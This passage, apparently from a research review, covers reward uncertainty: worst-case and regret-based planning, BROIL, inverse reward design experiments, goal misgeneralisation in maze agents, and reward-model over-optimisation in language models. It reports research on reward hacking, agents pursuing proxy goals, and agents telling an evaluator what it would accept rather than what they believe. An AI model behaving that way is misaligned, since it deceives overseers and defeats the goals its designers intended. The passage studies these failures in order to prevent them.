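- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- The robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers from each square, with a pattern that depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to these numbers using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain.
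- The robot received the same numbers, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer attached rewards to the labels.

In the first three versions, the cautious robot largely avoided the lava. In the second, for example, it went to a target that registered as one on both sensors, while a literal robot could head for lava that registered as a target on one of them. Both robots did much worse in the fourth version. With several squares of lava on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target, and the labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to work out what it was unsure about. The paper shows the lava rates in bar charts without exact figures.

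Treating the written reward as evidence and planning for the worst case clearly worked better than taking the reward literally. But no robot averaged over the same posterior, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the worst-case rule. The researchers also used no human designers, instead drawing the written rewards at random in the first two versions of the experiment and choosing one themselves for the other two.

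### Worst case by step or by route

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their two forms of worst-case planning. Picking the worst sampled reward separately at each step was much more reliable than picking a single worst reward for the whole route.

They suspect that this was because the robot had only a limited sample of rewards. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each kind has an independent one-in-ten chance of being very bad under any sampled reward. With 50 samples, there is about a 98% chance that all three kinds are very bad in at least one sample each, which is enough for the step-by-step method. To guard against all three at once, the whole-route method needs one sample in which they are all very bad, and there is only about a 5% chance that any of the 50 is like that. With many more samples, the whole-route method might do as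 well as the step-by-step method.

The researchers think that setting zero to the average from training worked best because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route similar to those from training. Such a route has the same score whatever lava is worth. A route across three squares of lava gains or loses three times the value of one square, and the worst sample determines its score.

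Another zero point in the comparison was, in effect, a smoothed version of the value of the best route under each reward. Subtracting it turns maximin into something close to minimax regret. This zero point did worse than the training average, which is weak evidence against minimax regret.

### Avoiding good surprises

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object has a 99% chance of being worth 50 points and a 1% chance of being worth −1. If the robot's sample includes even one reward function that gives the object −1, the robot leaves the object alone. The Lavaland experiments could not measure this loss, because the only unfamiliar terrain in them was harmful.

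*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) offers a planner that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. With a multiple of 0.1, the object above scores about 47, and the robot takes it. Lava that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 scores −10, so the robot still avoids it. But the planner also penalizes uncertainty about how good an outcome will be, so an object that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 100 scores about −148, although it cannot do any harm.

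In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the agent maximises the written reward minus a penalty for departing from an existing base policy. If the written reward is sufficiently correlated with the intended one, this score gives a lower bound on how much the intended reward improves. The method has a similar drawback to worst-case planning, because an agent that avoids exploiting errors in the written reward can also miss real improvements. The paper proves that in some tasks, some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but no policy raises the bound above zero. This can happen when the improvement requires an action that the base policy never takes.

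### Adjusting the amount of caution

Designers may want a robot that accepts some risks. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine averaging with CVaR. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy with the highest value of:

λ × average value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Designers set λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the agent averages, and at 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the disk-space example, with CVaR covering the worst fifth of cases, the agent compresses the files and deletes nothing (D) when λ is below about 0.52. Between 0.52 and 0.83 it archives most of the files and deletes some (C), and above 0.83 it deletes all but the recently opened ones (B).

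For a finite sample of reward functions, BROIL is a linear programme solvable in polynomial time. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues' first test concerns a factory with many machines, each in one of four stages of ageing. The factory can replace a machine's parts, which is expensive, or do nothing. Doing nothing usually costs little, but it can damage the machine, and very large costs become more likely as the machine ages. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions from these beliefs about the costs and measured CVaR over the worst 1%.

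The averaging policy never replaces any parts, because doing nothing costs less on average. The most cautious policy sometimes replaces them in the second and third stages, and always does in the fourth. Policies between these extremes give up a little average value for a large improvement in the worst cases. The cautious policies mix the two actions to hedge, because the costs of replacement and neglect are uncertain in different ways. A factory that divides its machines between the two is less exposed to a bad surprise about either.

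This test measures how much average reward the factory would lose by being cautious, but not whether it should accept that loss. Brown and colleagues scored the policies against the same beliefs the planner had used, so averaging was bound to do best on average. The cautious policies would look better than they did here if the planner had underestimated the chance of serious damage, and worse if it had overestimated it.

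### One demonstration, several possible goals

In the second test, an agent must find the exit from a grid of white and red squares. A single demonstration reaches the exit across white squares. It suggests red squares are worse than white ones, but not by how much. It also doesn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red squares. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions that might explain the demonstration.

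The averaging policy takes the shortcut across the red squares. The cautious policy depends on how the agent measures performance. One version of BROIL uses each policy's value. At its most cautious, it still crosses a red square at the far right, because white squares might carry a penalty too and a long detour crosses many of them. The other version subtracts the demonstrator's value under each hypothesis, so it scores a policy by its largest shortfall from the demonstrator rather than from the best policy. At its most cautious, it avoids red squares completely, because the demonstrator never entered one. Both versions use the same posterior and the same worst fraction, here 5%, so the difference in routes comes from the choice of zero point, as in the disk-space case.

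Brown and colleagues also ran two older methods. LPAL, a maximin method that compares its policy with the demonstrator's, avoided red squares. But it was also designed to match how often the demonstrator encountered each colour, so it behaved erratically and did not always reach the exit quickly. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL did better than both on average and in the worst cases.

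This result is limited evidence about maximin and averaging, because both older methods did badly partly by matching the demonstrator's frequencies, which neither decision rule requires. Comparing settings of λ within BROIL is fairer, and there a more cautious setting never has a higher average value. Again, the researchers scored every policy against the posterior rather than a known intended reward.

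### From grids to simulated robots

BROIL needs a complete list of states and actions, and the probability of every move. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement, so an agent can learn by trial and error in tasks with continuous movement. In each round of training, the agent tries out its current policy and scores the results under every sampled reward function. When it adjusts the policy, it gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy did worst. If λ is 0.5 and CVaR covers the worst tenth, each of those reward functions has eleven times the influence it would have outside the worst tenth.

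In one test, a simulated robot could take a shortcut over grey terrain. The shortcut was worth 5 points on average, with a 5% chance of losing 500. The robot went straight across when λ was high, avoided some of the grey terrain when λ was 0.45, and avoided almost all of it when λ was low. But training became unstable near 0, and a policy trained at 0 did worse than one trained at 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases. Concentrating on a few bad hypotheses can therefore make an agent harder to train without making it safer.

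Javed and colleagues then tested the rules against a known intended goal in two tasks. In TrashBot, a robot should pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. It learns from three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. In the other task, a robot arm should reach a target without entering an uncertain region that no demonstration had entered. The table gives averages per episode.

| Reward the agent maximised | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
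|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Mix of average and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, hedging improved the robot's ordinary performance as well as its safety. The preferred demonstrations tended to stay in the white area inside the border, so they were consistent with several goals. The most likely reward gave a small bonus for being in the white area, and a robot optimising that reward mostly collected the bonus. The mean reward valued being in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish. But many hypotheses penalised being there, so a robot had to collect rubbish to do well under those too.

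The robot arm faced much the same problem as the robot in Lavaland. The demonstrations gave no information about the uncertain region, and its value in the sampled rewards ranged from −1 to +1. Both the mean and the most likely reward happened to give the region a positive value, so agents that used them often entered it. At the target, the results for the mean reward and the mix differed too little to matter, given how much results varied between episodes.

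In the Atari game *Boxing*, the hedging agent landed an average of 23.9 more punches than it took. None of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7. The mean and most likely rewards both put heavy weight on hitting the opponent and none on the risk of getting hit.

Among the small tasks, these results support hedging most directly, because the mean, the most likely reward and the mix were all tested against the same intended goal. However, for TrashBot and *Boxing*, Javed and colleagues report the best setting of λ, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and a designer who doesn't know the intended goal couldn't choose λ that way. The robot arm and *Boxing* results also come from only three training runs each. As in Lavaland, the unfamiliar region was something to avoid. An arm that had to cross a harmless but unfamiliar region to reach its target might have done better with the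 mean reward.

### Using regret to choose questions

An agent can plan around its uncertainty about the reward or reduce it by asking questions. Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret for both purposes in their 2009 experiments. The designer first gives a lower and an upper limit for each reward. The agent cannot compare every reward function within those limits, so it builds a list of difficult ones, a technique called constraint generation. It finds the best policy for the reward functions on its list, then searches for the reward function that gives this policy the largest regret and adds it to the list. It stops when the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already listed.

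The disk-space agent can find its minimax regret policy this way. Suppose it starts with only H1 (free as much space as possible) and considers only single policies, not random mixtures:

| Round | Hypotheses listed | Policy chosen | Largest regret on the list | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 | A | 0 | 45, under H2 |
| 2 | H1, H2 | B | 10 | 40, under H3 |
| 3 | H1, H2, H3 | C | 25 | 25 |

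In the third round the last two figures agree, so the agent keeps C. With three hypotheses this saves no work, but with thousands of possible reward functions the agent may need only a few. In the experiments, the gap between the last two figures shrank quickly at first, so an agent short of time could stop early. The search for the worst case was the slow part, but a faster approximation had an average error of well under 10%.

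After finding a policy, the agent asks the designers whether one particular reward is at least b, the midpoint of that reward's possible range. Either answer halves that range. The designers don't have to give a number, because the agent can pose the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other first multiplies each range by how often the agent's policy, or the rival policy that causes its largest regret, would collect that reward. Suppose one reward has a range of 10 and the policies collect it 0.1 times on average, while another has a range of 4 and they collect it three times. The simpler method picks the first reward, even though it could change the policy's value by at most 1 point, while the weighted method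 picks the second, which could change it by up to 12.

They tested both methods, with minimax regret and with maximin, on 20 random tasks that each had 10 states and 5 actions. Minimax regret with weighted questions did best. It found a policy with no possible regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 rewards. It had found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed the rest to prove it. After the first few questions, its policies even had a higher guaranteed minimum than those chosen by maximin, which maximises that minimum, because its questions were more useful.

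The agent managed this while leaving most of its uncertainty in place. It asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. At the end, the ranges had 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% when the agent always asked about the widest range.

The second test was closer to a real problem. Two servers shared three units of computing resources while demand for each server changed, which gave 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based agent asked about 12% of the combinations, while the maximin agent asked about 68%. Asking fewer questions matters because a server would have to run long simulations to answer each one.

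These experiments are good evidence for choosing minimax regret over maximin when an agent can ask questions, but they did not include averaging. They also assumed that the true reward lay within the designer's limits and that every answer was correct. Real designers may confuse the reward for being in a state with the value of what the state leads to. Someone might rate an empty disk highly because it lets other work go ahead, and the agent would then count the value of that work twice. Regan and Boutilier recognised this problem but did not address it.

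In 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh used minimax regret to choose which possible side effects an agent should ask its user about. The agent knows its task but not which features of its surroundings the user would mind it changing, so it leaves those features alone until it has permission. A cleaning robot might ask about a rug that blocks its best route, but not about a vase in a corner it has no reason to visit.

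### Asking designers to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of small choices. In its example, Alice is designing an agent that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She writes a reward that includes price and stopovers but, without noticing, leaves out overnight flights. In training, the agent correctly picks a $7 direct flight.

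Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best available. In the new method, Alice chooses between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second because the overnight flight effectively costs her $9. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, so Alice would never have revealed this preference by writing a reward that worked in training.

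The agent picks the question from which it expects to learn the most:

expected gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the goal were known

Suppose two goals are equally likely. If a person would answer "yes" half the time under either goal, the answer is unpredictable but uninformative, and the expected information gain is zero. If the person would answer "yes" 90% of the time under one goal and 10% under the other, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits, where one bit would identify the goal with certainty.

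Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers. The agent chose among 100 flights described by 20 features in one task and moved around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects in the other. After each of 20 questions, they measured the agent's regret in 100 new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and carefully chosen ones did better still.

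The agent in these tests planned with the mean of its posterior, so it was averaging. It still did well, because the questions had removed much of the uncertainty that mattered. The choice of rule probably matters most for an agent that cannot ask questions or has not asked any yet.

Regan and Boutilier's agent asks only what it needs to know for its current task. This saves effort if the task stays the same, but the agent would know little about most of the rewards if the task changed. Mindermann and colleagues' agent tries to learn the goal itself, which takes more effort but prepares it for new environments.

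Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method, too, would learn nothing about lava from maps without any. Liampas therefore has the agent collect the environments it meets while in use and ask the designer about them in batches. The designer answers the same question separately for each environment, since a reward function that works well in one may work badly in another. The agent plans cautiously until it has learned the reward, so it avoids lava and gold alike at first but can start collecting the gold once somebody has told it which is which. Liampas reports that this method learned more accurately and with less effort than its predecessors, and adapted quickly to new features.

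### When the true goal is missing

Nearly all these agents had the intended goal, or something close to it, among their hypotheses. Mindermann and colleagues drew the true reward from the agent's own list of possible reward functions, which usually contained a million. Their simulated designer also made mistakes at exactly the rate the agent assumed. In TrashBot, the researchers told the robot which three features might matter, and it only had to learn how much each one mattered.

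In one test, Mindermann and colleagues left the true reward out of the set the agent considered. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but every reward in the set scored each feature separately and added the scores. The agent became confident but still had high regret in new environments. A more cautious rule would probably not have helped much, because such a rule relies on disagreement among the hypotheses, and little remained by then. The agent did much better when it could consider combinations of features, even though the questions it asked the designer still used the simpler rewards.

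Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the same weakness in their own method. If the robot in Lavaland described each square only by its amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three would probably not represent the intended reward well. They also assumed that designers make independent errors, which would be false for a designer who keeps forgetting the same kind of hazard.

Conflicting evidence can mean that the agent's model of people is wrong. Suppose the agent uses a written reward to estimate a parcel's value at about 0 points and a person's behaviour to estimate it at about 10, each with a standard error of 1. Bayes' rule combines these into an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 0.7, so the agent becomes more confident in a value that neither source supports. In 2021 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Rohin Shah and Herke van Hoof proposed falling back on a broader distribution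 when the sources conflict, so that the agent treats either one as possibly correct. However, the agent learns less from both sources as the distribution gets broader.

The tasks were also small enough for a person to list every feature that might matter. Liampas used a 12-by-12 grid, and Javed and colleagues reduced *Boxing* to three yes-or-no features: whether the agent hit its opponent, got hit or stayed away. An agent that manages a company's files would need features for live projects, audit records, other departments' servers and anything else its staff might care about. If any of those were missing, the agent's posterior could show as little uncertainty as the one in Mindermann and colleagues' failed test.

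## Training experiments: minimax regret against the wrong goal

The agents in the small simulated tasks kept an explicit list of possible goals, but most AI systems don't. Training adjusts a neural network until it earns a high reward. If pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward in training, the finished network may pursue either one.

Suppose a mouse learns to search a maze for cheese, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then lead to the same route. If someone later moves the cheese, a mouse that has learned the second goal runs skilfully past it to the empty corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of this kind of failure. It is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but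 uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different decision rule prevents goal misgeneralization. They compared averaging with minimax regret over different mazes instead of different goals. The reward was known and correct throughout.

### How an averaging agent can learn the wrong goal

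A level is one configuration of the task, such as a maze with particular positions for the mouse and the cheese. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a separating level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than an amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is ordinary, and most others are separating.

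Training seldom finds the best policy exactly. Let ε be the tolerated error, so that training may stop at any policy whose average value is within ε of the best, with all values between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if separating levels make up a share α of training, and α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can pass. The proof constructs one:

1. Take a policy that is best for the proxy goal on every level and does badly under the intended goal on the separating ones.
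2. On ordinary levels it loses nothing, by definition.
3. On separating levels it loses at most 1, because values lie between 0 and 1.
4. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerated error.
5. In use, separating levels make up a larger share β. The policy loses more than C on each, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose the tolerated error is 0.01 and one training level in 200 is separating. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.005 on average, so it passes. If 90% of the mazes it meets later are separating and it loses 0.8 in each, its average loss is 0.72.

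The theorem shows that training can produce such a mouse, but not that it will, and the result depends entirely on the tolerated error. If every maze had some chance of appearing and training found the policy with the highest possible average reward, the mouse would go to the cheese every time. The mouse can see the maze and there is only one reward, so it never has to give up value in one maze to gain it in another. The disk-space agent had to make such trade-offs because it couldn't tell which goal the company had in mind.

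### What minimax regret adds

Minimax expected regret chooses the policy with the smallest average regret against the worst possible mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best policy under any mix of levels from the same space:

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can take the best route in every maze. That policy has no regret anywhere, and the smallest possible maximum regret is therefore 0.
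2. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε against the worst mix.
3. The levels that the mouse meets in use are one of the possible mixes, so its average regret there is also at most ε.

Minimax regret doesn't require anyone to know what the proxy goal is or which levels separate it from the intended one. A mouse that seeks the corner fails the test because an adversary, a second program that picks the levels, is free to pick only mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In effect, the tolerated error ε limits the loss on every level, whereas under averaging it limits only the total. If the adversary can miss the worst mix of levels by up to η, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

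Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best under every mix of levels must have a maximum regret within ε of the lowest achievable, even if a training method other than minimax regret finds it.

Maximin gives no such protection. In some mazes, walls cut off the cheese, so every policy is worth 0. Like a reward hypothesis under which nothing matters, these mazes make maximin rank all policies equally but do not affect minimax regret.

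Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that picked the levels where they scored lowest. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents earned so little reward that they learned almost nothing, and they did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

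### Three grid worlds

The main experiments used 13-by-13 mazes with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The last column gives the approximate share of separating levels the averaging method needed to learn the intended goal.

| World | Ordinary level | Separating level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
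| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a point and uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good plan when keys are scarce, but if chests are scarce instead, an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

The averaging method was domain randomisation, which draws training levels from a fixed mix. The alternative was regret-based environment design, introduced by Michael Dennis and colleagues in 2020, which adds an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions of it. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same fixed mix but keeps a stock of those with the highest regret for the agent to train on. ACCEL also makes small random edits to levels in the stock, such as adding a wall or moving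 the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a separating level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible score on each level. The researchers tried calculating this score exactly, by finding the shortest route to the cheese or comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests. They also tried estimating it as the agent's highest score so far on that level, which requires no special knowledge of the task.

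### What the agents learned

The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on no separating levels and on only separating levels. They then tested the agents on separating levels. When domain randomisation failed, the agents had learned the wrong goal but could still find their way. They did well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they still reached the corner or the dish, or collected spare keys.

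In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were separating, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of these methods. With one exception, the adversaries picked separating levels much more often than the fixed mix included them, so the agents got far more practice at telling the goals apart. Still, when the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents failed to collect it in certain positions.

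The adversary still needs a way to reach a separating level. When the fixed mix contained none, the main versions of PLR and ACCEL learned the wrong goal, but a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese still learned the right one. Designers who haven't thought of a proxy goal can benefit from this method only if their simulator happens to be able to produce the situations that expose it.

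Regret-based runs in the two cheese worlds took about twice as long as domain randomisation, because the adversary also has to try out levels that the agent doesn't train on. The researchers therefore gave domain randomisation 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish instead of 200 million. With 0.1% separating levels, it gradually learned the intended goal. With fewer such levels, it still didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps. So extra computing time alone doesn't explain the advantage of regret-based methods, at least in that world.

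The 10% and 1% figures depend on the experimental setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn about. When the input marked each once, all the methods were fairly robust even with few separating levels. Marking the dish more times made domain randomisation much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. In CoinRun, a different game, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough to prevent the problem.

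Designers who know which situations distinguish the goals can include plenty of them in training and use averaging. The experiments support minimax regret mainly as a way to find rare situations that the designers don't know about, so they are weaker evidence about which rule an agent should use when it has to choose between goals.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation even though it was the most flexible method. In a maze with only three chests, an agent rarely opens many of them by luck, so its highest score on a separating level is often far below the best possible.

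Suppose the best possible result on each of two levels is three chests, and the agent opens one on average in both, so its true regret is 2 on each. On the ordinary level it once opened three by luck, so its estimated regret is also 2. On the separating level it has never opened more than one, so its estimated regret is 0. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary level and drops the separating one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because biased estimates misled it more than they misled PLR.

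Exact regret is rarely available outside such small worlds, because calculating it requires the best policy, which training is meant to find. *TRACED* (2025), another regret-based method, describes two common substitutes, the highest score so far and the amount by which results exceeded the agent's own predictions. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level. That result concerns true regret, not the substitutes.

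Some newer methods choose training levels without using regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favours levels with high "learnability", meaning levels the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This is a sensible way to teach a skill, but it could leave a wrong goal undetected. A mouse that always runs to the corner and waits there never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the method would treat that maze as too hard to be worth practising. Nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote.

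### Why the wrong goal may come first

A simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, with no walls inside the maze, suggests why training finds the proxy goal so easily. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) put the cheese in the corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese, wherever it was, only in the last stage. Each change was fairly sudden, as regret fell and a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

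Elliott and colleagues explain this with an idealised Bayesian learner, which prefers a simple policy until it has seen enough evidence to justify a more complex one. Ignoring smaller terms, it switches after n episodes, where:

n / log n = extra complexity / reduction in regret

A corner-seeking policy has regret only on separating levels, so making those levels ten times rarer makes the reduction in regret ten times smaller. If that raises the right-hand side from 1,000 to 10,000, n rises from about 9,100 to about 117,000. Choosing more separating levels lowers n, which fits the success of the regret-based methods. However, the formula describes the idealised learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still unknown.

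The order of training may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then retrained most of them on a second object. They tested the agents on pairs of objects, many of which the agents had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

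Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new features. A mouse that has trained for a long time on ordinary levels might therefore keep some of its attraction to the corner after later correction. That would be a reason to look for separating levels early, but Brown and Young did not test regret-based training.

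*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports related behaviour in a language model agent. The agent solved every maze in which it needed a key to open a door. With the door removed, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour, much as spare keys did in Keys and Chests.

### Missed rewards and real harm

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that much theoretical work on misaligned AI measures performance against the best possible result, and so cannot distinguish a missed gain from a catastrophe. They include Abdel Sadek and colleagues among those who measure performance by regret. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would have if the world followed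 a simple course unrelated to their preferences. In their *Minecraft* example, people have spent a long time building a city, and the orthogonal value is roughly that of a world of random blocks.

An agent does harm if it lowers the value below the baseline, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer the value gets to the orthogonal value. Suppose a company's files are worth 100 as they stand (the baseline) and a disk of random data is worth 0 (the orthogonal value). An agent that leaves the files worth 95 has destroyed 5% of their value, and one that leaves them worth 10 has destroyed 90%.

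By this standard, a corner-seeking mouse does no harm, because it earns 0 for missing the cheese, the same as if there were no mouse. The cheese experiments therefore measure missed rewards and include no harm comparable to deleting a project.

The theorem about minimax regret covers harm if the reward function counts it. If the agent has the option of doing nothing, the best policy is at least as good as doing nothing, so a policy with a regret of at most ε scores at most ε less than doing nothing. A very small bound on regret therefore rules out serious harm, but a bound of 25 points, like the one for the disk-space agent, still allows some.

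### When the reward itself is in doubt

The most important limit on this evidence is that the agent receives the correct reward in the levels that separate the two goals, so someone must already have decided to reward reaching the cheese rather than the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that designers may well get the reward wrong in these unusual cases. They suggest that future work should treat the goal as uncertain there.

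If the written reward is wrong, regret-based training could produce worse behaviour than domain randomisation. Suppose a designer's reward accidentally gives points for crossing lava. A robot that avoids lava then has high regret under the written reward, so the adversary picks more maps with lava and the robot learns to cross it, whereas domain randomisation might seldom have shown the robot any lava.

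Part of the theory still applies if the intended goal is a hidden feature of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to levels that the agent cannot fully see. If two levels look the same but call for different actions, no policy can be best in both, so some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee then becomes:

shortfall ≤ ε + (unavoidable regret under the worst mix − unavoidable regret under the actual mix)

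For the disk-space agent, each "level" is one of the three reward hypotheses, and the unavoidable regret under the worst mix of them (the least favourable prior) is 25. If the company always wants as much space as possible (H1), an agent that knew this would have no regret, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 25. C, which archives most old files, falls short by exactly 25. If the company's goals instead varied in the proportions of the least favourable prior, the guarantee would allow no shortfall, and no policy would do better than C on average.

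Unavoidable regret can also stall training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once an agent reaches its regret bound on all levels, the adversary choosing its training levels picks only those where the agent cannot improve further. Their example combines T-shaped mazes, worth 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, with ordinary mazes worth 0.9 for success and 0 otherwise. If the agent can't see which arm of the T holds the goal, guessing earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. Regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

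An agent unsure of its designers' goal would face many such T-mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement similar to Beukman and colleagues', in which training continues to reduce regret elsewhere once the maximum regret is as low as it can go. The adversary would also need a common scale to compare regret across goals.

An agent can avoid some of the regret by using evidence that arrives during the task. Lutz and colleagues bar their policies from using memory because an agent with memory could infer from its observations which decision process it was in and adapt. An agent unsure of its goal might learn about it from a user's objection or an answer to a question.

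The search for separating cases would probably carry over best. An adversary could take two reward functions that both fit the evidence and look for situations where the best policy for one does badly under the other. Designers could then say what they want in those situations. For example, they might never have thought about audit records, but they could say whether to keep them after seeing a plan that deleted them.

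However, the answers have to be right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions and earn reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that always earns the highest possible reward gives the answers the evaluator would accept rather than the ones the agent believes. Finding more cases of the same kind for such an evaluator to judge would only reinforce the wrong goal.

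Even perfect feedback in training may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes during training. The agent may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These two goals lead to different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An adversary could find such code, but the engineer would wrongly label it correct.

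## Language models: combining several reward models

The maze experiments assumed a correct reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a question. Developers of language models therefore use people's judgements to train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Because the scores are estimates, developers can hedge against errors by training several reward models and combining their scores.

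### How a reward model learns and how it fails

People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make these choices as probable as possible under a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of answer 2 − score of answer 1))

If the answers score 3 and 2, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. If they score 4 and 2, the chance is 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and can vary from one prompt to the next.

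Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training makes high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

Both methods can optimise the reward model's score too far, a form of reward hacking called over-optimisation. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as optimisation continues, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers first improves and then declines. They measured quality with a larger "gold" reward model instead of people, and most later studies have done something similar. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that this rise and fall in quality is inevitable for a broad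 class of selection methods, including best-of-n. It proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, that searches for the point at which to stop optimising.

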